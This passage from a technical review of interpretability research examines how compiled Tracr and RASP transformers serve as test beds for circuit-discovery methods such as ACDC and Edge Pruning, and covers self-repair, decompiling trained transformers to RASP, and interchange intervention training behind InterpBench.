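and the slope of a with respect to that position's score is a(1 − a). In a Tracr model, a selected position scores 100 and the bos token 50, so g = 50 and the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²². If an ablation lowers the selected position's score to 0, practically all the attention moves to bos. The gradient estimate for the same change is 100 times the slope, which is still practically zero. If g is only 2, as it might be in a trained head, the slope is about 0.105, and the estimate is at least of the right order:

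| Case | Gap before and after ablation | Slope before | Estimated change in a | True change in a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, one position selected | 50 → −50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | −2 × 10⁻²⁰ | −1.00 |
| Graded attention | 2 → −2 | 0.105 | −0.42 | −0.76 |
| Tracr, two positions selected | 0 → −100 | 0.25 | −25 | −0.50 |

In the last row, two selected positions tie at 100, and the ablation lowers the score of one of them to 0. Extending the slope at the tie in a straight line gives an estimated drop of 25 in that position's attention weight, although a weight can't fall by more than 1. The actual drop is 0.5, so the estimate is 50 times too large.

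Some methods reduce this error with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between the original and ablated values. In the first case, ten evenly spaced points (gaps of 45, 35 and so on down to −45) give an estimate of −0.13, still far from −1. Almost all of the change happens while the gap is close to zero, and the nearest points, at 5 and −5, are too far away to capture most of it.

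These errors only affect the part of a head that computes its attention pattern. With that pattern fixed, the head's output is linear in its input, so a gradient gives the right effect. In `frac_prevs`, a gradient method could find the edge that supplies `is_x` to the averaging head but misjudge the one that supplies the positions. That mistake would be only weak evidence against using the method on a language model. Trained heads can also put nearly all their attention on one token, but even at a weight of 0.99 the slope is about 0.01, some twenty orders of magnitude larger than in the Tracr case.

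Compiled heads are easy to interpret by eye because their attention is all-or-nothing. Each head's attention pattern is its RASP selector divided by the number of selected positions. Trained heads seldom follow such a simple rule; the "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M, for example, does not.

### No layer normalisation

In a Tracr model, the readout acts directly on the sum of everything the components have written to the residual stream, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each component contributes to the output. Layer normalisation would complicate this calculation, because its rescaling depends on all the components together.

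As a simplification, suppose normalisation only divides the stream vector by its length. If the vector has a component of 6 in the direction of the correct answer and 8 at right angles to it, its length is 10 and the readout gets 6/10 = 0.6. If a researcher ablates a head that supplied 3 of the 6, the length falls to about 8.54 and the readout gets 3/8.54 ≈ 0.35. The head's measured effect is therefore about 0.25, although it supplied half of the original 0.6, or 0.3. Testing a method on compiled models does not show how it handles this effect.

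### Zeros, and two perfect scores

Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero, as Gupta and colleagues point out. In `frac_prevs`, two of the four layers do nothing. Ablating an edge outside the circuit therefore has no effect on the output. In a trained model, nearly every edge has some effect, so circuit discovery requires deciding which effects are large enough to count.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models. One was `frac_prevs`, which they call tracr-xproportion. The other, tracr-reverse, is a three-layer model that reverses a list. Their answer keys had 10 and 15 edges, respectively. Since these models don't output probabilities, the researchers measured the effect of an ablation by the distance between the model's output and the correct one. They also tested HISP and Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. These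 were the edge AUROCs:

| Program | Replacement value | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xproportion | From another input | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| xproportion | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| reverse | From another input | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| reverse | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With zero ablation, ACDC found both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. With interchange interventions, the kind of ablation that Conmy and colleagues prefer in general, it did badly. (Their text says that ACDC did better than the other two methods on reverse in this setting, but their table puts HISP well ahead.)

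ACDC's score of 0.200 may come from ties rather than from ranking the edges backwards. Conmy and colleagues drew their curves pessimistically, which in effect counts ties as errors. A method that found 3 of the 15 true edges and no false ones, but couldn't rank the rest, would score 3/15 = 0.2.

One reason for the poor results is that an interchange intervention has no effect on a value that is the same in every input. The averaging head in `frac_prevs` depends on the position encodings, but position 2, for example, has the same encoding in every input. Swapping in the encoding from another input changes nothing, so ACDC deletes the edge that carries the encodings to the head. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the position encodings in the replacement inputs. Without this step, they recovered none of the components that depend on position alone.

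The scores in the table include this correction, and the paper doesn't explain why they remained so low. It is probably partly because compiled variables have few possible values. `is_x` is always 0 or 1, so a value from another input is often the same as the original. The coordinate `one` never varies, but zero ablation removes even constants like this.

Zero ablation did worse on trained models. ACDC's edge AUROC against three hand-found circuits, with effects measured by how much the model's output probabilities changed, was:

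| Behaviour | From another input | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a Python docstring (4-layer model) | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Naming a later year (GPT-2 small) | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | 0.869 | 0.539 |

A researcher who tested ACDC only on the compiled models would have chosen zero ablation, which does barely better than guessing on IOI. The hand-found answer keys are imperfect, but their errors probably don't favour interchange interventions on all three tasks.

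Another experiment used a small trained model that continues repeated sequences, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Zero ablation generally led to circuits that matched the full model better. But when Conmy and colleagues scrambled the model's weights, HISP and SP with zero ablation could still find subgraphs that scored well, even though the scrambled network had no such circuit. They took this as a sign that these methods are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

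*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) used the same two programs to test Edge Pruning, a method that considers all edges together. It keeps the model's weights fixed and gives every edge a number z between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets z times the edge's normal signal plus (1 − z) times its replacement value. Gradient descent adjusts all the z's to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many as possible towards 0. The method then rounds each z to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 make up the circuit.

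Bhaskar and colleagues followed Conmy and colleagues in using zero ablation for the compiled models, and they recovered the circuits for both programs, reverse and xproportion, perfectly. For reverse, it was easy at first to remove too many edges or too few, which they solved by increasing the number of training steps to 6,000, compared with 720 for xproportion. On a compiled model, a researcher can tell when the settings are right by comparing the result with the known circuit, but nobody has a known circuit to compare with for a language model.

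### What a perfect recovery can mean

Finding the circuit in a compiled model doesn't take an interpretability method. For any two components, a researcher can multiply the matrix that the first uses to write to the residual stream by the matrix that the second uses to read from it. If the product is zero, no information can pass directly between them. In a model like `frac_prevs`, listing the nonzero products should give the circuit, or something very close to it, without running the model. In GPT-2 small, nearly every product is nonzero, so the same procedure would return nearly the whole graph.

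A perfect score on a Tracr model shows that the software tracks edges correctly and that the method keeps the parts that matter. However, it gives very little evidence about whether the method can tell a weak but real contribution from an irrelevant one. Every positive threshold worked equally well on the compiled models, but on IOI, ACDC's results depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues got nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit found by hand, but none were the heads that push against the right answer. At about 0.004, ACDC found those heads, along with several others that nobody had documented.

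These two programs also can't be used to tell which of two good methods is better, because ACDC and Edge Pruning both had perfect results on them. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the two methods on a varied set of IOI sentences, using circuits that leave out 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. They measured the KL divergence between each circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. ACDC's circuit scored 0.92 and Edge Pruning's scored 0.25. For comparison, choosing at random between the two names in each sentence would score 0.69.

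A compiled model also has only one correct circuit. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points, the circuits they found were about equally faithful, but any two typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges. Some edges seem to be interchangeable, so it is unclear what would count as perfect recovery.

### One task per model

A compiled model runs only one program, so a method that returned every component that does anything would be nearly right. In GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit has 1,041 of about 32,900 edges, or roughly 3%. Most of the other edges are useful for something, such as getting the grammar right, so a method has to separate them from the edges that matter for choosing the name. Researchers usually handle this with a replacement prompt that keeps the sentence the same and changes only the names.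 It is hard to test how well a method works with a badly chosen replacement prompt on a compiled model, because the model has no other tasks to separate out.

In trained models, it can also be unclear what counts as one task. Bhaskar and colleagues studied how CodeLlama-13B, a language model for programming, evaluates expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They looked for one circuit when the prompt gave an instruction and another when it gave three worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 of the model's 3.9 million edges, and they shared 653. With the instruction prompt, the model got 72.5% of the expressions right using only the shared edges, compared with 82% using all its edges. Whether the model has one circuit here or two is partly a matter of definition, whereas a compiled model's circuit is its program.

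### No backups

A network compiled with Tracr computes each variable once. If a researcher removes a component that the program needs, no other component can replace it, so ablating components one at a time works well for finding the necessary ones.

Ablating components one at a time works badly in cases like Wang and colleagues' toy example of two identical circuits. Suppose each circuit is a single head. Ablating either head alone has no effect, so a method that scores each head separately gives both a score of zero. ACDC does slightly better. It removes the first head it tests, because the other still produces the same output. Removing the second head would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it and returns half of the mechanism.

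Since the discovery of the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, other researchers have found such self-repair in many language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) showed that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation, since it rewards a network for having backup components.

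Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every attention head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training text, using only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in the later layers, but removing them still made a small, noticeable difference.

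Some of the apparent repair comes from heads that oppose the right answer less after an ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablated GPT-2 small's three main name movers on IOI sentences and compared every later head's contribution before and after. The two heads that normally make the right answer less likely accounted for 39% of the repair. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), later work by Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation, the effect in the 0.25 example above, and another part to a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons.

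*Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions the word "repair", arguing that the opposition is already present in the unmodified model. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and another head always subtracts a third of whatever they add. Removing the name movers takes away 3 but also removes the 1 that the other head was subtracting, so the logit difference falls by only 2. A third of the damage seems to have been repaired, although no head has taken over the name movers' role. On IOI, the paper identifies seven heads whose behaviour follows the size of the ablation as it predicts, and all seven offset other heads' contributions in this way.

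Real backups also seem to exist, and ordinary ablation tends to miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether ranking 141 heads in GPT-2 small by importance would place the eight documented backup name movers near the top. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model gave an AUROC of 0.60 for identifying the backups, little better than guessing. Removing the three main name movers first, then ranking heads by how much their importance grew, raised the AUROC to 0.94. An ordinary Tracr model has no backups to find, so a test on one would not show this method's main advantage.

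A programmer could build redundancy into a compiled model by using RASP to compute the same fact with two attention heads and combine the results with an elementwise "or". This would reproduce the two-head example above with a known answer, which would be a useful test, but trained backups behave in more complicated ways. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copying became less active in suppressing it, almost stopping by the tenth removal.

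The same paper then kept the retrieval heads and blocked only their direct input to selected backup heads. The backups didn't compensate, and a few contributed slightly less than before. Their earlier response must therefore have been to something other than the loss of that direct input, perhaps to changes in the components between them and the retrieval heads. A two-head "or" has no components in between, so a method could analyze it perfectly and still misinterpret the backups in a language model.

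## Whether training arrives at the algorithms people construct

Results on a constructed network are a better guide to trained ones if training tends to produce the same algorithms. Training doesn't always do so, even when researchers start from the finished algorithm and leave very little for training to change.

### Training a single matrix

When Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled models, training could change only one matrix, W, and had to minimise

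L_out + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²

where L_out is the error in the final output, and hᵢ and ĥᵢ are the outputs of layer i in the original and compressed models. The second term is there to preserve the algorithm. A compressed model that reaches the right answer by other means pays a penalty at every layer where its output differs.

For `frac_prevs`, this mostly worked, and W kept the variables that the program needs. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, regardless of the task, didn't pick out those variables.

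In the sorting model, the penalty did not preserve the one-hot code for each number's target position. For a list of five numbers, the compiled model stores position 3 as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, while the compressed model apparently stores it as a single quantity.

Lindner and colleagues call this both a setback and an opportunity to learn which representations networks favour. They could have given training more freedom, for example with a different matrix at each layer, but the model would then have been less constrained to follow the compiled algorithm. Ordinary training has no compiled weights to start from and no penalty on layer outputs, so there is even less reason to expect it to arrive at a particular programmer's encoding.

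### What a transformer can express and what it learns

A compiler proves that some setting of the weights carries out a program. Gradient descent may never find that setting.

Parity, whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even, is a standard example. It is awkward for attention, which computes averages, because changing one digit in a sequence of 1,000 moves the average by only 1/1,000 but flips the answer. People have still built transformers that compute it. Shaw and colleagues cite a 2022 construction by Chiang and Cholak that needs more numerical precision as the input gets longer. They also wrote three ALTA programs for parity and asked what each would look like if a network had to learn it from sequences of at most 20 digits.

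Their answer relies on a minimal program, which they get by deleting every rule, and every condition within a rule, that makes no difference to the training examples. Learning the deleted parts wouldn't improve a network's performance on the training set, so the remaining program is a prediction of what training could teach.

| Program | Method | Layers | Minimal version on 21 to 40 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
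| Sequential (Absolute) | Passes the running parity from one numbered position to the next | One per position | Fails, because it has no encodings for the new positions |
| Sequential (Relative) | The same, but finds the neighbour by looking one place to the left | One per position | Works |
| Sum + Modulo | Counts the ones with an attention head, then looks up whether the count is odd | One | Works only if there are no more ones than in training |

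To test the predictions, Shaw and colleagues ran each program on the training sequences and recorded all its variables before and after every step. They then trained the MLP layers to reproduce these steps and compiled the rest of the network. The resulting networks succeeded and failed on the same kinds of sequence as the minimal programs. A theorem supports this result. The compiled MLP weights are a local optimum, meaning that slightly changing any single weight increases the training loss, if and only if the program's rules are minimal for the training set. The theorem guarantees that a good solution exists, but not that training will reach it.

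Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer in the ordinary way, on only inputs and correct answers, and all of them behaved like the minimal Sum + Modulo program. They generalised to some longer sequences, but not to sequences with more ones than they had seen in training. A network with shared weights and enough layers could in principle have learned the relative program, which generalises better and has fewer rules (7 against 31 in the minimal versions). Training seems to have produced the program with the fewest layers rather than the one with the fewest rules. However, this is an inference from where the networks failed. Shaw and colleagues did not identify the algorithm in the weights, and any other method that depends on the number of ones could fail in the same places.

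The result was similar for their program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Its minimal version got every example right on the hardest test sets, which contain longer commands or new combinations of familiar parts. Trained transformers generalised poorly on all of these sets, and adding layers didn't help, even up to 256 in the encoder and 256 in the decoder.

Something similar may hold outside transformers. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compiled algorithms into graph attention networks, where attention runs only between connected nodes. Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent is best at learning algorithms that many processors could finish in a few parallel steps. Breadth-first search, which explores all the neighbours of the current nodes at once, is such an algorithm. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before backing up,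 and probably has no fast parallel version. The networks learned breadth-first search more easily, even when the researchers controlled for the length and complexity of the step-by-step examples. The researchers call their hypothesis preliminary and mention other possible causes, such as the difficulty of tracking where to back up to.

Their third algorithm, Bellman-Ford, shows how a network can give good answers without running the textbook procedure. Bellman-Ford finds shortest paths by keeping a running total of distances at each node. In the usual architecture, edge lengths influence where a node attends but never enter the values it receives, so the network has no natural place to keep these totals. Networks still learn the task well. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that the distances either pass through the attention weights or are added up in the layers that decode the answer. They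 had to change the architecture before they could compile the textbook version into it.

### Conjectures about which programs training can find

Some learned algorithms do work on inputs longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers tend to learn the simplest RASP program that fits their training data. If that program is also correct on longer inputs, the network should be too. For this purpose they defined RASP-L, a version of RASP without the operations they considered hard to learn, including certain calculations with position numbers. Relying on intuition, they also excluded the Sum + Modulo approach to parity. Shaw and colleagues point out that their own test supports both exclusions, because neither kind of program is minimal when the training inputs are limited in length.

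A more formal conjecture uses C-RASP, a relative of RASP whose programs can only count, compare and combine true-or-false statements. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program that recognises properly nested brackets. In words, it is:

```
opens     = number of "[" so far
closes    = number of "]" so far
violation = opens < closes
balanced  = no violation so far, and opens = closes
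```

On the input `[ ] ] [` it computes:

| | [ | ] | ] | [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `opens` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `closes` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `violation` | no | no | yes | no |
| `balanced` | no | yes | no | no |

The totals are equal at the end, but the program rejects the string because of the violation at the third bracket.

The conjecture is that C-RASP can express every language that a transformer can learn from short strings and then recognise at greater lengths. C-RASP can't express parity or the flip-flop languages. Flip-flop languages require remembering the most recent of certain symbols. An example is the set of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A C-RASP program can count the 0s and 1s, but it can't work out from those counts which came last.

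There is little theory yet to explain why training should find such programs. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of examples a transformer needs to learn a C-RASP program. For a network with L layers and width d, the bound is proportional to L × d divided by the accepted error, whereas a cruder argument would give L × d² in place of L × d. But the bound applies to a learner that repeatedly draws all its weights at random until the network makes no mistakes on the training set. Nobody trains transformers this way, and the paper reports no experiments.

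### Reading programs out of trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can arrive at RASP-like algorithms. Its decompiler works on small transformers trained in the ordinary way, whereas earlier decompilers recovered programs from networks that Tracr had compiled.

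The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP with graded attention. Every path that information can take through the network gets its own variable. The only approximation is replacing layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation. Any network that tolerates this change can be rewritten, so the existence of a program means little. The programs can also be enormous. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became 56 lines and a four-layer model became 16,201,616 lines.

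The method then prunes the program, much as Edge Pruning prunes circuits, removing whatever has no appreciable effect on the output. The programs for both of those models shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one. Where possible, the method also replaces learned matrices and MLP layers with simple operations from a library. Huang and colleagues consider a decompilation successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the model at every relevant position.

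They trained the models on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Training inputs were up to about 50 tokens long, and test inputs were up to 150.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Best model works on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Doesn't work on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
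| Formal language | 17 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. On parity, the best model got 93.9% of sequences right at the training lengths but only 63.2% at lengths from 101 to 150.

These were favourable conditions. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many combinations of depth, width and training settings, and kept the model that did best on long inputs. They also trained ten models per task that differed only in their random seed:

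| Task | Work on longer inputs | Decompiled | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of zeros and ones | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
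| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

On the counting task, only one run in ten learned a general solution. The link between generalising and having a short program is weaker here than in the first table. Two models for the interleaved task had short programs but failed on the longest inputs, and three models that correctly copied long strings could not be decompiled.

The last two columns matter when scoring methods by circuit edges. Ten runs on the most-frequent-character task produced seven different pruned graphs, all implementing the same program. Two networks can therefore run the same algorithm through different connections, so predicting which algorithm training will find is not enough to predict the circuit.

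#### How close the programs come to hand-written ones

Transformers trained to copy sequences without repeated tokens learned the algorithm that theorists had predicted. One attention head labels every position with the token before it. The next head attends to the earlier position whose label matches the current token and outputs the token at that position. Researchers call this pattern an induction head, and it also occurs in language models.

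One of the bracket models, trained to recognise strings in which brackets nest at most four deep, learned a trick that Tracr also uses. Attention can only give the model the fractions of tokens so far that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the beginning-of-sequence token. After that token, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, these fractions are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Since there is exactly one beginning-of-sequence token, its fraction can serve as the unit. The other two fractions differ by 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is open. Tracr's `selector_width` uses the same token to turn an average into a count. Models trained on two other nesting depths gave the two kinds of bracket unequal attention and learned more complicated versions of the algorithm.

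For sorting, the trained model learned a different algorithm from Tracr's. Tracr's program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, then moves them all to their places at once. The trained model writes its list one number at a time. At each step, an attention head favours the smallest number larger than the one just written, and an MLP layer sharpens this into a single choice. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the model writes 4 and then 9, the next number up. The output format probably explains much of the difference, because a model that writes one number at a time can use the number it has just written to select the next. Still, the trained model has no counting step, so a researcher who expected Tracr's algorithm would have searched for the wrong mechanism.

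#### Where decompilation fails

The flip-flop language described earlier was among the 17, and its result is hard to reconcile with the C-RASP conjecture. No C-RASP program can recognise the language, yet a transformer with one layer and one head scored 100% on it at all tested lengths. Decompilation failed on this model because its layer normalisation performed a computation that a linear operation couldn't reproduce. The network may have found a solution outside the RASP family, or the test strings may seldom have contained a run of 2s long enough to cause errors. The conjecture is about all lengths, so success at 150 tokens doesn't refute it.

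High accuracy on the training lengths also did not show that a model had learned a simple algorithm. One copying model was right on 99.9% of short inputs after 1,400 training steps, but the method could not decompile it until later in training, when the model was also accurate on long inputs. To test whether decompilation failed only because models behave erratically on lengths they have never seen, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest, and looked for programs that matched them on short inputs alone. This helped with three models. The other three seem to use complicated mechanisms even for the inputs they handle well.

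Huang and colleagues expect their method to fail on trained models that don't generalise to longer inputs, and regard this as a finding about transformers more than a defect of the method. Their models are small, have one task each, and encode positions the way GPT-2 does. They think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, but suggest that one might contain such programs for individual tasks. The presence of induction heads is a hint of this, but nobody has yet decompiled a language model with this method.

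### Gradient descent inside a prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. One proposed explanation is that their attention layers carry out gradient descent on the examples. This explanation is based on a hand construction that von Oswald and colleagues published in 2022. A simple version takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict y for a new input x_q with a linear rule, y = w · x. Start from w = 0 and take one gradient step of size η on the average squared error (with the customary factor of 1/2). The new weights are

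w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for the new input is

w · x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

An attention head without the softmax computes a sum of the same form. It multiplies the query x_q by each key xᵢ and uses the products to weight the values yᵢ. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3 and η is 0.4, then the gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and a prediction of 6. The products of the query and keys are 3 and 6, so the head computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. Additional layers can take more gradient steps.

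Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such attention layers on regression problems of this kind, and training arrived at the algorithm that a person had already written down. The trained networks made predictions very similar to those of gradient descent, and in some cases their weights matched the construction.

Whether this result extends to language models is disputed. Shen and colleagues objected in 2023 that the networks in these experiments had been trained explicitly to learn from examples, whereas a language model acquires the ability as a by-product of predicting text. They also argued that the hand-set weights have properties that real models lack. Their most intuitive objection was that rearranging the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, whereas the sum above is the same in any order. When they compared prompting with actual gradient descent on LLaMA-7B,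 a language model from Meta, the two changed the model's outputs in different ways. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

Some researchers had measured how similar the effects of prompting and gradient descent are inside language models, and had taken high scores as support for the idea that the two work alike. Deutch and colleagues found comparable scores in untrained models, which can't learn from examples. A variant of gradient descent that respects the order in which layers compute matched better, so the idea isn't ruled out. But the construction is convincing mainly for networks whose architecture and training task closely match its assumptions, and language models meet few of them.

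### Putting hand-written parts into trained networks

A researcher who thinks a trained component runs a certain algorithm can write that algorithm by hand, replace the component with it and check whether the network still works.

The best-known case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task in 2023. The network represents each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and 60° is 2. It doesn't need to add the angles directly, because

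cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

allows it to work with products of cosines and sines. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its distance from the sum. The right answer, 2, scores cos 0° = 1, and its neighbour 3 scores cos 30° = 0.87. The real network repeats the calculation with several different spacings of the angles, which separates the right answer more clearly from its neighbours.

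Lindner and colleagues cite an improvement from replacing parts of this network with idealised versions, which suggests that the learned parts were noisy approximations of the hand-written ones.

However, replacement tests only what a component computes. A lookup table and a formula with the same outputs would both pass, so the evidence is most detailed when the replaced parts are small. Success with one network also doesn't show that another training run will learn the same algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati cite later work that distinguishes a "clock" algorithm from a "pizza" algorithm among learned solutions and emphasises how varied such solutions can be.

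Cammarata and colleagues did something similar for vision in 2021. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, contains neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. The researchers studied how earlier neurons feed into these curve detectors, then set the weights of their own version by hand. This is a demanding test of an explanation because every weight has to come from it.

Huang and colleagues have automated part of this work. Their decompiler tries each function in its library as a substitute for a learned MLP layer, fits a matrix that translates the function's output into the form later layers need, and keeps the substitute if the program still matches the model. In the model that copies strings without repeated tokens, library operations could replace every learned part. In the sorting model, nothing in the library matched the MLP layer closely enough, so they had to work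 out what the layer does by examining its outputs on sample inputs.

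## Training networks to follow a known circuit

Researchers make semi-synthetic models by choosing an algorithm first, then using gradient descent to find weights that carry it out. When they swap hand-written code into a trained network, they instead start from the network and guess at its algorithm.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced the basic technique, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret, rather than networks for testing other methods.

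IIT needs two models. The high-level model H is a program with named variables, and the low-level model N is the neural network. The researcher draws up an alignment Π, which assigns to each high-level variable V a set of components Π(V) in the network. Training then makes the same swap in both models. Take two inputs, a base b and a source s. Run both models on b, but give V and Π(V) the values they would have on s. Write IntInv(M, b, s, V) for the output of a model M after such a swap. The loss is

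L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)))

summed over pairs of inputs, where Loss is an ordinary error measure such as cross-entropy. The program supplies the right answer for each swap, and gradient descent moves the network towards it.

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example, a network that computes "p and q". In the program, V₁ is a copy of p, V₂ is a copy of q, and the output is true if both are. The network has two hidden units aligned with these variables:

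h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero, which is correct for all four inputs. But each unit also contains a trace of the wrong input, and swapping h₁ reveals it. These are the pairs for which the program's answer after the swap is "true":

| Base (p, q) | Source (p, q) | h₁ from source | h₂ from base | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
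| true, true | true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, true | true, false | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | false |
| false, true | true, true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | false |
| false, true | true, false | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | false |

Swapping h₂ produces three more errors. There are 16 pairs of inputs and two variables, so the network agrees with the program on 26 of 32 swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. No actual input produces any of the three failing combinations of h₁ and h₂, so testing the network's ordinary answers would never have exposed the problem. A single IIT update raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the ordinary answers.

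If the loss reaches zero, the network provably responds to every aligned swap as the program does. It can also do so while the loss is still above zero, as the "and" network did on all 32 swaps, because the loss also depends on how far each output is from its target.

### The leak

That guarantee covers only the components in the alignment. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a program that computes 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit. The network can have perfect accuracy and respond correctly to every swap at the aligned node while the other two nodes still affect its output.

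Here is one way this could happen (the numbers are the author's own). Node A outputs x. Node B reads A's output and doubles it. Node C always outputs 2. The network adds up all three, while the alignment credits A with the whole calculation. For a base of 1 and a source of 4:

| Node swapped | Network's output | Output if A really did everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 5 |
| A | 4 + 8 + 2 = 14 | 14 |
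| B | 1 + 8 + 2 = 11 | 5 |
| C | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 5 |

IIT never swaps B or C, so training never covers the case in the third row. A benchmark built on this network would have incorrect ground truth and would penalize a method for correctly reporting B.

### Three losses

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which Gupta and colleagues developed to close this gap, combines three losses. The first is L_IIT. The other two are

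L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U))
L_behaviour = Σ Loss(y_b, N(b))

where y_b is the correct answer for the base input, N(b) is the network's ordinary output, and U is a component that the alignment leaves out. In words:

- **IIT loss:** after a swap inside the circuit, the output should change exactly as the program's does.
- **Strictness loss:** after a swap outside the circuit, the output should still be the right answer for the base input.
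- **Behaviour loss:** with no swap at all, the output should be right.

In the 3x + 2 network, the strictness loss penalises the third row of the table, so training has to move the doubling into A. The loss doesn't affect C, because C's output is the same for every input. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that components outside the circuit can still make such constant contributions.

The first version of SIIT updates the weights three times per batch, once for each loss. The IIT and behaviour losses have a weight of 1, and the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a sweep over four tasks, components outside the circuit affected the output when the strictness weight was too low, and the circuit followed the program less closely when it was too high. Results also vary with the random seed. In a test on seven tasks with ten seeds each, the accuracy on swaps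 inside the circuit after 20 passes through the data had an average standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

### The models in InterpBench

INTERPBENCH (2024, revised October 2025) contains 86 models. Of these, 85 began as RASP programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. Tracr compiles each program, and the compiled model serves as the high-level model for training a new transformer. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while the Tracr model usually has one or two, so the new one has spare heads that a method should reject. Each Tracr head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP corresponds to the MLP in that layer.

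The remaining model performs a simplified version of the IOI task. Its circuit has one duplicate token head, one S-inhibition head and one name mover head, each corresponding to an entire layer of a six-layer transformer.

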